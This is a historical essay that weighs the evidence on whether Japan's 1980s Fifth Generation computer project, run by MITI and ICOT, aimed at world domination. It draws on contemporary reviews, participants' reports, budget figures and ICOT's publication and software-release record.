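# Was Japan's Fifth Generation computer project a plan to dominate the world?

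## The project and the Western story about it

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese national research programme on computers for artificial intelligence (AI) that ran from 1982 to 1993. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, funded it, and a new institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), did the research. ICOT's researchers wanted to build machines that used many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge instead of only calculating. Many American and British writers of the 1980s saw the project as a coordinated national attempt to defeat IBM, then the world's biggest computer company, and take over the computer industry. Japanese planners said openly that they wanted to lead in computing, but showing that they had a secret or predatory scheme would require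 separate evidence.

MITI announced the project at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in Communications of the ACM. ICOT opened on 14 April 1982. Two Americans visited it that August, the Stanford University computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, became the best-known statement of alarm about the project. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an abridgement in the magazine Creative Computing, describes forty researchers at long tables on the twenty-first floor of an office tower, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a remote machine. Eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi,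 NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba) and two national laboratories had lent the staff, each for three years.

ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in his mid-forties. He had resigned from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory to take the job, which was startling in a country of lifetime employment, and he insisted that everyone under him be younger than thirty-five. When his hardware committee brought him a two-year plan for the first prototype, which its members already thought reckless, he lost his temper and asked them to do it in a year and a half. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought he was on a personal campaign to destroy the stereotype of the Japanese as energetic copyists.

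The name "fifth generation" comes from counting computers by their components: vacuum tubes first, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Later generations are harder to define. The early ones followed IBM's product families, as Gaines explained in the mid-1980s in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, but IBM's later machines changed so little in design that some specialists doubted there had been a fourth. Because a new generation replaces the old one, foreign readers could easily take the name of a research programme to mean that existing computers would soon be obsolete.

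Fuchi's group built its plans on logic programming, which means writing a program as logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski in London had invented it, and its best-known language is Prolog. Suppose a programmer stores one fact, that boiler 3 is at 420 degrees, and one rule, that any boiler above 400 degrees must be turned down. When a user asks which boilers must be turned down, the computer finds the rule whose conclusion fits the question, checks the rule's condition against the stored fact and returns "boiler 3". The programmer does not specify the order of these steps.

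The boiler rule comes from *The Fifth Generation* (Thornburg, 1983), a column in the magazine Compute! that also explained the project's unit of speed, logical inferences per second (LIPS). One logical inference is one use of an if-then rule. Thornburg put an Apple II at about 100 LIPS and the big computers of the day at no more than 100,000. The Japanese target was up to a billion. A program with a very large store of rules spends most of its time searching for the relevant one, which is why there was interest in having many processors search at once.

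Americans had recent reasons to take a Japanese industrial plan seriously. Schlossstein (1983) listed them in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, written for the Dallas Morning News: Japan had become the world's largest car maker, built more than half of the world's television sets, and dominated the market for 64K memory chips, the standard memory component of the time. Meanwhile American productivity had stagnated. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) gave another reason in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*. He wrote that journalists had tired of the energy crisis and that the West was ready for "another bout of viewing with alarm".

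American companies were still far ahead in computers. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history of the episode, draws on a 1983 analysis by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to explain why this lead was not more reassuring. Customers stayed with their existing suppliers largely because their programs would not run on other suppliers' machines. If a new kind of machine made those old programs less important, the American advantage could shrink quickly, even if Japanese firms never beat IBM at building IBM-style computers.

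### The argument of *The Fifth Generation*

The book began with a phone call in the spring of 1982, in which Feigenbaum told McCorduck that the Japanese were putting large resources into AI. Her agent soon auctioned the proposal among publishers. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled that several of the bidders had turned down her earlier history of AI. Books about how much smarter the Japanese were in manufacturing and trade were doing well, and she and Feigenbaum "were going to tell the world that their computers might be smarter too". In *Reviews of Books*, Fehling (1983) introduced the finished book to readers of AI Magazine as a best seller, "at least around Palo Alto".

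Feigenbaum had a personal stake in AI. He led one of the main groups working on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. He had also co-founded two companies that sold AI software, as the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in his October 1983 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. This does not make the argument wrong, but it may explain why American accounts of a Japanese plan centred on logic programming and parallel machines were mainly about expert systems.

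Feigenbaum and McCorduck opened with Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, who held that knowledge let a general conquer without bloodshed. They argued that the modern battlefield was the international marketplace, and that the wealth of nations, once based on land, labour and capital, would now depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. They drew on the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had forecast a "postindustrial society" organised around theoretical knowledge. They thought Japan was the first nation to act on this idea.

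Expert systems supplied the technology, and a few already worked in 1983. In the Daily News that April, the science editor Edward Edelson described DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules, and PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease using the methods of a single physician who was good at explaining himself (transcribed by the blogger rbielak in *Blast from the past*). A program needed hundreds or thousands of rules, and a "knowledge engineer" needed about an hour of interviewing to extract each usable one. By one estimate, only 50 to 100 people in the United States could do the work. Feigenbaum expected the field to overcome these limits. According to McCarthy's summary of the book, knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s.

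The argument then moved from technology to national power, a step on which much of the domination story depends. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted the Japanese planners as saying that the project would foster creative technology for Japan's own computer industry and give the country "bargaining power". They then restated this more strongly in their own words, saying that if the project succeeded, the Japanese would "acquire leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad". They also expected the knowledge used in designing Japan's ordinary manufactured goods to improve them so much that the Japanese would dominate those markets too. By about the mid-1990s, they thought, the new technology would give Japan "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world".

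Yet the motives they attributed to the Japanese were mostly defensive. Japan had 110 million people in an area slightly smaller than Montana, with almost no natural resources and little farmland. They wrote that Japan's survival as a nation and its self-respect were at stake.

They estimated that America had a lead of two to three years in the necessary technology, and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". *The great race*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor (August 1983), listed their five options for America: muddle through, form industrial consortia, start a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or create a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory, but their inclusion of a joint venture suggests that they did not see the Japanese project as a hostile scheme. Reviewers disagreed about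 the scale of their proposal. Weizenbaum took it to be comparable to the moon landing, while McCarthy found them "properly cautious" about what kind of project was called for. At the end of the abridgement they wrote that they had resisted calling the situation a crisis, and invited Americans to join the Japanese and other nations in an adventure.

### Four claims that can be tested

The domination story combines several claims, and each needs different evidence:

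1. Japan's government and companies acted as one.
2. Their aim was to displace IBM and the United States.
3. Japan would take foreign knowledge and keep its own results.
4. Success would give Japan economic power over other countries.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck made the claim about economic power explicitly, and the press repeated it without softening it. The reviewer for The Christian Science Monitor reported their prediction that the country which introduced the new machines would rise to "world economic and strategic preeminence". In May 1984, Birss wrote in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a review for New Zealand's The Press, that success "could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power". He also quoted the British electronics manufacturer Clive Sinclair, who had endorsed the book and called the Japanese quest the greatest battleground of the century: "If we lose, we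 are out of the game."

Feigenbaum and McCorduck partly supported the claim that Japan aimed to displace the United States. They predicted that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, and they presented this as strategy rather than luck. Schlossstein put the intention more bluntly, reporting that they wrote that Japan was "trying to dominate AI research and development". It is harder to find IBM described as a target. McCorduck remembers that she and Feigenbaum were hard on the company, but for its long aversion to AI. Some of the combative language came from IBM itself. She says that at a party in April 1983, its head of research, Ralph Gomory, called the Japanese challenge a life and death struggle.

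Some of the fear about American markets also came from a separate MITI-funded project, an eight-year effort begun in January 1982 to build very fast machines for numerical calculation. Gaines pointed out that these machines could compete directly with the successors of American supercomputers such as the Cray-1, whereas ICOT's were not meant to compete with any existing product. He complained that much of the press coverage had treated the two projects as one. Edelson's article, for example, described the Fifth Generation as an effort to build "supercomputers that can see, listen, talk and think". A reader who knew that MITI was pursuing the supercomputer market, but not that ICOT was a different organisation with a different aim, would reasonably have concluded that ICOT was pursuing it too.

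Western writers used the term "Japan Inc." for the idea that Japan's government and companies behaved like a single firm. Schlossstein conveyed the idea without using the term. He described MITI as the wartime Ministry of Munitions under a new name, still forming strategy in the same way, and he presented the Fifth Generation as the latest in a series that included Japan's wars and conquests since 1895. Feigenbaum and McCorduck admired MITI's guidance, but their own reporting counts against the idea that the government and companies were united. They wrote that a minority of ICOT's researchers came from firms that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had contributed people "only under duress from MITI". In her memoir, McCorduck identified Hitachi as one of these firms. Its managers told visitors that MITI had "made them do it" and that they saw themselves as followers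 of IBM. NEC, by contrast, was determined to make the project succeed.

She misremembers which political villains Weizenbaum's review mentioned, but the text of the 1980s supports her on the main point. So does an August 1984 New York Times report by Andrew Pollack, a summary of which Laws (1984) posted to an online discussion group in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. The eight companies were not eager to pay for speculative long-term research or to part with more AI specialists. "But we need products for our customers before the 1990s," said an official of Fujitsu. The firms' unwilling participation is some evidence of the ministry's power over them, but it is poor evidence that ministry and firms were pursuing one plan.

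The claim that Japan planned to take Western research and withhold its own results has the least support. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the Japanese had for years sent "scientific emissaries" to study AI research in the West, but they worried that Japan would leak secrets. In a passage on defence that Weizenbaum quoted, they warned against letting the technology slip away to Japan because the country had "a longstanding casual attitude toward secrecy" in technical matters. Schlossstein, Birss, Thornburg and the Monitor's reviewer did not accuse ICOT of planning to withhold its results either, and Edelson noted that the Japanese had invited American observers to the 1981 meeting.

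Later retellings mostly made the project bigger. In 1982 the institute had forty researchers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the project eventually to involve several hundred scientists and about $450 million in government seed money over the decade, which industry would match or perhaps double. Reporters for the Los Angeles Times (1989) recalled a planned "multibillion-dollar" effort in which every major Japanese computer maker would join forces to "leapfrog" the Americans. Watkins also uses "leapfrog" in a retrospective, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. A much later account, The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, puts the number of researchers who joined in the thousands. Such accounts make the idea of a whole nation mobilised against America seem more plausible than it would have seemed to a visitor to the twenty-first floor.

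None of the writers from 1983 and 1984 quoted above used the words "plot" or "world domination" about the project. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because the archives of Newsweek, Time and the big American dailies may hold an example. The closest match is recent. The blogger who transcribed Edelson's article introduced it by saying that Japanese expert systems "were going to take over the world", though Edelson had written nothing of the kind. Writers at the time did use military language, such as talk of battlegrounds and struggles, but they were describing a contest in the open.

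### Objections at the time

Many specialists thought the alarm was exaggerated. In Edelson's article, Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, said that the Japanese were setting unrealistic goals and that AI was possible "over the next couple of centuries". But he agreed with Feigenbaum that American research was fragmented and that, without better organisation, the dominant supercomputers of the future would probably be Japanese.

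McCarthy had a different complaint. He wrote that Western computer scientists had used the project to spur on their colleagues and governments, and that the language of the debate had become "apocalyptic", as if only one country's computer industry could survive. In rough notes at the foot of his draft, he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death." He pointed out that ICOT had about forty people and was still a tiny part of Japan's computer effort, though it was due to grow. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programs was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed.

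Making computers reason about the everyday world, by contrast, required discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy's own field was programs with common sense, so when he visited ICOT he asked who was working on that. The answer was "no-one". He doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were the right people for it anyway. The lack of common-sense research is probably the most damaging observation anyone made at the time, because the predicted economic power depended on machines that could reason broadly, and common sense was a central part of that problem.

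He also distrusted the proposed remedy, a single government plan, because he thought it would reward whichever group had the best political skills. He preferred to fund researchers who proposed their own goals. He added that an American copy of the forty-engineer project, staffed in proportion to what American universities produced, would have twenty engineers and twenty lawyers.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had partly anticipated such doubts. They had themselves described the bare office and the forty researchers, and had conceded that the place did not look "propitious for revolution". Schlossstein reported their fallback argument on feasibility, that the spin-offs would be enormous even if the Japanese never built the machine. That is a fair point about research in general, but a much weaker reason to expect one country to gain a decisive advantage. McCorduck has since written that in 1982,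 despite Fuchi's will and MITI's backing, "the whole thing seemed to me terribly fragile". This is much more doubtful than the tone of the book, though she wrote it long after she knew how the project had ended.

Other reviewers were more comfortable with the tone. Thornburg wrote that this was no "scare" book meant to justify trade barriers, but "more a call to arms". Birss used the same phrase and added that the book was a polemic that had achieved its aim. The distinction matters for the domination story because Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted Americans to do what the Japanese were doing, only sooner and better, rather than keep the Japanese out.

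Weizenbaum's attack was the fiercest. The authors had warned that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". Weizenbaum replaced the computer with "national socialism" in that passage and suggested that Goebbels could have spoken it. He mocked their "geriatric robot", a machine that would listen to old people's stories without getting bored. He also accused them of promotional writing and of giving no references for their opponents' views. He was calm about Japan itself. He expected "some remarkable hardware" but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and thought the prospects for full success very dim.

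Weizenbaum also asked what the American project would be for. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had insisted that there were compelling reasons besides defence, but he reported that the remaining forty pages of their book gave none. He asked, "Are there really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose?"

Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered in the issue of 8 December 1983 with an open letter to "our old pal" Joe. They wrote that the robot was an obvious joke and that his substitution game would work just as well with "reading and writing" in place of the computer. Weizenbaum replied in the same issue that they had not defended their scholarship. In particular, he correctly noted that they had not identified the work in which, they claimed, the mathematician John von Neumann had argued at length that computers would never be intelligent. They also had not answered his question about winning and losing,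 and neither letter mentioned Japan.

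## What the Japanese planners said and spent

MITI started planning the project in 1979, three years before ICOT opened. It worked through the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) in Tokyo, where the main committee met under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. According to the membership list in JIPDEC's report, the other members included professors from Keio and Kyoto universities, Fuchi and a colleague from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, and managers from Matsushita, Oki and Mitsubishi Electric. A shipbuilder and the Fuji Bank also sent people.

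Researchers led the technical work, and a seat on a committee commits a company to very little, though anyone who believed in Japan Inc. could cite that list's mix of officials, manufacturers, professors and a banker. Gaines recorded that Hideo Aiso of Keio chaired the subcommittee on computer architecture, Fuchi the one on theory, and Hajime Karatsu of Matsushita the one on social needs. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who visited ICOT in 1983, thought the plan was the most valuable thing the project produced. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes how the planners brought Japan's leading experts together, collected information from the best people worldwide, built a consensus and distributed the result, "especially to Japanese industry".

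The planners presented their work to foreign researchers in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. Moto-oka edited the English-language proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, which an Amsterdam publisher sold to the public. The keynote was a preliminary report on the project, and the next paper discussed what society would need from such computers.

The public announcement means the project was not secret, but it is weaker evidence about motive. The planners were speaking to foreigners, so they had good reason to stress the benefits to foreigners, and a conference is also a good way to find out what the visitors know. Still, a ministry that hoped to surprise IBM is unlikely to have given it ten years' notice and a technical outline. The planners were also open about their interest in competition. They used the phrase "bargaining power" themselves, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted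 it from them.

MITI also invited foreign organisations to take part, although the project ended up entirely Japanese. A bibliography posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012) lists a front-page story in the Japan Economic Journal of 2 November 1982 headlined "IBM hopes to join Japan in Computer Development". The headline is weak evidence of what either side intended, but it suggests that not everyone in Tokyo saw IBM as the enemy.

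### The stated aims

The most useful short account of Japan's stated aims is a trip report by Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli researcher in logic programming. ICOT listed it under 1982 in its collection of visitors' reports, and it was published in 1983. In a passage reproduced in the online encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, Shapiro described the project as part of "Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry". He wrote that it would support original research and share the results with researchers abroad to refute the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge and contributed none of its own.

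These two aims can be reconciled, because a country that wants credit for originality has to publish its results. Shapiro (1992) quoted another line of the old report, which expected the project to "elevate Japan's prestige in the world". A plan to monopolise the technology would have worked against that goal. Shapiro was a sympathetic visitor repeating what his hosts told him, so his account is good evidence of what they wanted foreigners to believe and somewhat weaker evidence of what they believed themselves.

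David H. D. Warren, who had built one of the first fast Prolog systems, was also sympathetic to the project. In *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, Warren (1982) wrote in AI Magazine that Japan had announced a national project to develop "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". McCarthy was less sympathetic to the plan but also emphasized innovation. In a draft of his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, he wrote that many people, including Japanese, thought Japan had relied too much on imported science for its self-respect and for the technological independence it needed for further growth. He saw the project as one attempt to break the habit of copying.

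The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page from Japan's computing society, attributes the project to a national policy of developing as a technologically advanced nation "while making an international contribution". It says MITI chose the name "fifth generation" to suggest technology that was pioneering by international standards.

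The social aims were the broadest. Torrero listed higher productivity, energy conservation, medicine, education and expert consulting for the government among the proposed uses. At the Tokyo conference Karatsu said that people had always had to adapt to computers, but that in future "the machine itself will come to follow the order issued by man". A promise that general is hard to test, and most governments would attach something like it to a research budget.

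In April 1984 Fuchi told David Ahl of Creative Computing that he expected the main effect to be on personal computers "rather than mainframes or supercomputers" (Ahl 1984, *Progress on the project*). Mainframes were the centre of IBM's business, so this was an odd emphasis if the project was meant to defeat IBM, though he added that the same basic technology could go into computers of any size. He thought it unrealistic to expect the applications Feigenbaum had described, such as better yields for fishing fleets, within ten years. He also admitted that he had long held "a very skeptical opinion of AI".

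When Ahl asked about spin-offs, Fuchi said there had been none and that the institute was not looking for any. He thought companies could pursue quick returns without a national project. He wanted America and other countries to cooperate in creating the new generation of computers. But Fuchi was talking to an American magazine, and a director may not know or share his ministry's reasons for paying him.

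### The case for a commercial motive

None of these statements names IBM as a target, but MITI's earlier projects did target IBM. This is the best reason to doubt that the ministry had suddenly become interested in knowledge for its own sake. Tim Ray, a British researcher who interviewed officials and company staff in Japan, set out the history in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993), the source of the figures below.

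| Project | Years | Public money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTAC | 1962–66 | Half the cost | A machine to compete with IBM's 1401 series |
| New Series | 1972–76 | ¥70.3 billion, with similar sums from the firms | A full range of computers to challenge IBM's 370 series |
| VLSI | 1976–80 | ¥30 billion of ¥72 billion | Catching up with the United States in very dense memory and processor chips |
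| Fifth Generation | 1982–93 | About ¥54 billion, with nothing from the firms | Computers for knowledge information processing |

FONTAC failed, partly because IBM brought out a better range during the work. The New Series was much more successful, and Japanese makers matched the performance of IBM's 370 machines at prices 15 to 20 per cent lower. MITI then backed the chip project after rumours that IBM was planning a new "future system", and by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in making such chips. A Western executive who knew this history could reasonably expect the next MITI computer project, which involved many of the same companies, to have the same purpose.

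The staffing supports the suspicion too. By April 1984 the manufacturers had supplied 35 of ICOT's 42 researchers, who would eventually take what they had learned back to their employers. Treleaven said that the committees and conferences gathered information from around the world and passed it quickly to Japanese companies. Gaines suggested a further economic reason for the project. Chip factories were becoming so productive that in the long run only consumers could buy enough of their output, and consumers would buy that many computers only if anyone could use them. That need would explain speech recognition, expert systems and the rest of the programme. This was Gaines's reconstruction, however, and he quoted no planner who had reasoned that way.

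Carl Hewitt, an MIT computer scientist, put the case most bluntly, though long afterwards. In *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems* (2009), he wrote that after its success in memory chips, MITI hoped to enlarge the victory by "taking over the computer industry". He also quoted a 2004 remark by the logic programmer Marek Sergot that the project "aimed to leapfrog over IBM".

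This is the most direct support for the claim about IBM, but it is weak. Hewitt cited a 1986 study for the history of the chip project but gave no source for MITI's hopes. He had argued against logic programming for decades and treated the project's failure as evidence for his own rival approach. He also mistook ICOT for the project's official name. He may still be right about the ambition. He also reported that MITI wanted to show that Japan could innovate and not just copy, which agrees with what Shapiro heard in 1982.

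At the other extreme, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, asserted that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community. They were answering critics who complained that the project had produced nothing to sell. Their account is oversimplified and hard to reconcile with Shapiro's report or the planners' own talk of bargaining power. Most likely, MITI hoped for an industrial payoff, as it did from almost everything it funded, but had no worked-out plan for taking IBM's customers.

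### The ministry, the institute and the manufacturers

MITI had trouble commanding these companies even when IBM was the agreed opponent. In 1971 it decided that Japan had too many computer makers and offered the six largest substantial aid if they would merge into two or three groups. They resisted, the Ministry of Finance cut MITI's budget, and the mergers never happened. In the New Series project MITI did get the six to form three teams, but Ray found conflict between and within the teams. Even in the chip project, fewer than 20 per cent of the more than a thousand patents were owned jointly by two or more companies.

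The Fifth Generation project gave the firms less reason to cooperate. Michael Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, explained why in a 1989 working paper, *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*. In most earlier projects, a small central staff had contracted the work out, so a company could use public money to subsidise its own development. ICOT put everyone in a common laboratory with common targets, on research that had no obvious product at the end. The president of Hitachi agreed to serve as ICOT's president, but Cusumano reported that the companies declined to contribute money. He thought only Mitsubishi Electric, which had the contract to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

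In 1984 Ahl heard a more cheerful account, that many firms which had thought the project too idealistic were beginning to support it. They were lending about a hundred people part-time, and more than half of the resident researchers planned to stay beyond their three years. Any change of heart did not last. NEC, which McCorduck remembered as determined to make the project succeed, showed equipment without its logo at ICOT's 1992 exhibition. According to a Nikkei Business article that Ray cited, NEC wanted to avoid public association with the project.

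The firms were no keener to sell what ICOT designed. By 1989 many Japanese laboratories owned ICOT's Prolog workstations, which Mitsubishi made, but Cusumano found that few researchers outside the project seemed to use them. Fujitsu did introduce some tools based on Prolog. NEC sold an air-crew scheduling system that had come out of the first phase, though it used fairly traditional technology. Hewitt wrote that the companies refused to turn the parallel hardware into products.

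Fujitsu and Hitachi had a particular reason for caution. Both had chosen around 1970 to build computers that could run IBM's software, so a new kind of machine that made that software obsolete would have threatened their business as well as IBM's. On this point, the interests of "Japan" and of its biggest computer makers may have been opposed.

Relations between MITI and Fuchi's group were friendlier, but MITI did not simply give the researchers orders. McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* presents the project as Fuchi's idea and ICOT as an independent institution. Ten years later the researchers still needed allies to keep the ministry's support. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop of June 1992 as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare against the two MITI officials attending", in which one foreign logic programmer after another stood up to praise the project and ask for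 more time. MITI in turn answered to the Ministry of Finance. Ray quoted a complaint in *Nature* that MITI had to keep pursuing a machine with a thousand processors because it had promised one to the Ministry of Finance, even after other approaches to parallel computing looked better.

### The budget

In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) put the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. Ray and the IPSJ Computer Museum also give about ¥54 billion. That averages about ¥4.9 billion, or $38 million, a year over eleven years. Ahl reported that spending rose from ¥470 million in the first year to ¥5.1 billion in 1984.

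The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* puts IBM's research spending in 1982 at $1.5 billion, or ¥370 billion. In dollars, the Japanese project cost about one-fortieth as much per year. But the yen had almost doubled in value by the time Ishikawa did his conversion, and if both sums are kept in yen, the fraction is about one seventy-fifth. In yen, the whole eleven-year project cost what IBM spent on research in about eight weeks of 1982.

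The comparison is rough, since it rests on a single year from a secondary source, and IBM presumably spent more later in the decade. IBM's figure also covered all its products, whereas ICOT could concentrate on one line of research, and the Japanese total leaves out the companies' part-time staff and their own work on AI. None of this explains a gap of forty to one. A comparison with MITI's earlier New Series project may be more informative. That project really was a challenge to IBM, and it received about ¥14 billion of public money a year, nearly three times as much as the Fifth Generation project.

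Western readers saw larger numbers mainly because writers reported the proposed budget as if it were the actual one. MITI had expected companies to contribute, and when they did not, the project went ahead on about half of the proposed amount. Cusumano's figure of ¥50 billion over ten years therefore implies a proposal of roughly ¥100 billion, or about $435 million at the 1984 exchange rate. That is close to the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected from the government alone, before industry matched or doubled it. They may have mistaken the proposed total for the government's share and then added the companies' money again. The final cost of $417 million looks close to their forecast only because the yen had risen. At the 1984 rate it would have been about $235 million.

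ICOT's money came in yearly allocations, none of it from industry. *Generation Gap*, an article in a British computer magazine of the 1980s, said that ICOT had been founded "with a sum of £330 million" as a joint venture between government and industry. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times recalled a "multibillion-dollar effort" and compared it to the moon landing. That description is harder to explain, because even if Japanese companies had put in twice the government's expected $450 million, the total would have been $1.35 billion.

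## What ICOT did with visitors and results

Foreign researchers visited ICOT from its first year. What they could see and take home helps show whether Japan planned to take foreign knowledge and keep its own results. The visits alone do not settle this, because a visiting expert may teach his hosts more than he learns.

### Foreign researchers at ICOT

Some early visitors brought ideas the project badly needed. ICOT had started with Prolog, which could not describe several processes running at the same time. Shapiro had designed a version that could, and ICOT published his description of it in 1983 as its third technical report, according to the bibliography *ICOT TR*. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory of Imperial College London, who had designed another language of this kind, visited by invitation the same year. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda studied these languages and designed a simpler one, which became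 the core of KL1, the language ICOT used to program its parallel machines.

Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of ICOT, told this story in 1993 and credited all three foreigners by name. An American mathematician at the US Office of Naval Research in Tokyo then posted Furukawa's account to an internet newsgroup (Kahaner 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). Japan did use foreign knowledge, but its researchers acknowledged it, and the visitors benefited too. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) admitted to a "vested interest" in the project, which had become a huge experiment on the kind of language he had helped to invent.

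ICOT does not seem to have published a total number of foreign visitors, but it did collect the reports that many of them wrote. Its three volumes contain 27 reports for 1985 to 1988, 30 for 1989 to 1991, and 12 for 1992 to 1994. That makes 69 reports by 65 people, or about seven a year. The number of visitors must be higher, since these volumes leave out the first three years and some visitors may have written nothing. Even so, foreigners were a small minority in a laboratory that grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, according to Michard (1992), a French computer scientist.

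The authors included Kowalski and other logic programmers, as well as linguists and specialists in machine learning. A few of their titles mention a particular month or a summer. Evan Tick, an American who studied the performance of parallel computers, stayed much longer. He visited in February 1987 and returned that September for a year, on the first grant from a visitors' programme that ICOT ran with the US National Science Foundation. Tick (1992) wrote in his *ICOT Evaluation Report* that he had an "insider's view".

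The most official Japanese account of these exchanges is a MITI committee's *Final Evaluation Report on the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), published in Japanese. Individual researchers visited each other in the first three years. Regular workshops between pairs of countries began in 1985, and from 1989 foreign government agencies helped to organise joint research with shared tools.

Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, went through all of these stages. Stevens (1992) recalled in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that his involvement began in 1986 with Gigalips, an Argonne project that ICOT's work had inspired. In 1988 Argonne hosted a joint workshop on AI with ICOT. The two laboratories then set up a joint project, for which Stevens visited Tokyo several times, wrote programs in KL1 and helped install ICOT's PSI-II workstations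 and a network connection at Argonne. The US Department of Energy paid for his work.

ICOT's dealings with Argonne, an American government laboratory, are hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan was hoarding its technology. ICOT put its own machines there, where specialists could run them, measure them and look inside. The workstations were not much of a secret by then, since many Japanese laboratories had them. But ICOT also taught Argonne's staff to program in its new language, which an institute that wanted to keep its lead would hardly have done.

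Stevens also recommended that Japanese research leaders encourage "true collaborations", in which both sides set the objectives, pay for the work and manage it together. ICOT's foreign partners had evidently had less than that, since they could join the work but MITI and ICOT decided what it was. Even after six years of contact, Stevens was not quite sure that he had seen everything. He noted that Americans would have counted the project a success if it had solved a hard problem in AI or led a company to commit itself to a product, and asked, "Have these things happened but not been revealed?" Nothing in the later evaluations suggests that they had.

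### Publications, patents and free software

ICOT published its research throughout the project. It began a series of technical reports in 1982, though the total number is unclear, and held large international conferences in 1984, 1988 and 1992. Ray (1993), in *Japan's Use of Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Its Computer Industry*, compared the result to academic work at a Western university, much of which anyone can read.

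The MITI committee went further and said that ICOT had released its results on equal terms at home and abroad from the beginning. But Stevens urged MITI to make all basic results public "from the very beginning of any new project", which suggests that ICOT had not done so. He thought that this could change how American and European governments saw Japan. Both may be right, because the committee probably meant ICOT's papers, which had been available for ten years, and Stevens probably meant its programs, which had not. A foreign researcher could read how ICOT's operating system worked but could not run it or build on it.

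MITI made its clearest offer to foreign companies in 1989, when it approved the last stage of the project. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that, to attract international participation, the ministry would give Japanese and foreign companies free access to all copyrights and patents on the machine. The offer contradicts the idea that Japan was keeping the results for itself, but it came seven years into the project, and the short report did not explain the terms. "Free access" could have meant that licences would be free of charge, or only that every company could get one on the same terms.

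It is also unclear who held the patents. In the notice attached to its free software, ICOT stated that it, not the government, owned the copyright in those programs, which implies that the government owned some of the project's other output. MITI paid for all the research, and at the time the Japanese state normally kept the patents on research it commissioned, so the state probably held most of these. If so, the eight manufacturers did not own the inventions their staff made at ICOT.

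In June 1992 MITI announced that it would give the software away. According to ICOT's newsletter of 1 July, the first release had 71 programs, including 20 experimental applications and 19 programs for processing human language. Anyone could use, change, copy and distribute them. ICOT opened the files to users abroad on 7 August and to users in Japan on 7 September (ICOT 1993). The companies that had lent staff to the institute presumably knew the programs already, but giving foreign users access first would still be strange for a country trying to shut them out.

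Most of the 71 programs were of little use without ICOT's hardware. Thirty-six were in KL1 and 19 in ESP, ICOT's extended version of Prolog, and both languages needed special machines to run properly. ICOT supplied a substitute that ran KL1 on ordinary Unix workstations, but it was too slow and limited for large programs. Hervé Gallaire had been the first head of ECRC, a research laboratory that the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens had set up together. In his *Report on FGCS Project*, he praised ICOT's managers for "opening wide their doors" and welcomed the free software. But he wrote that outsiders lacked the machines and apparently a full specification of KL1, and that it seemed difficult to use only parts of the system.

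An innocent explanation is that ICOT had spent ten years building hardware and software for each other, so the software naturally ran only on that hardware. The institute also tried to fix the problem. In April 1993 it began a two-year follow-on project, paid for by MITI, mainly to move KL1 and its operating system to Unix computers.

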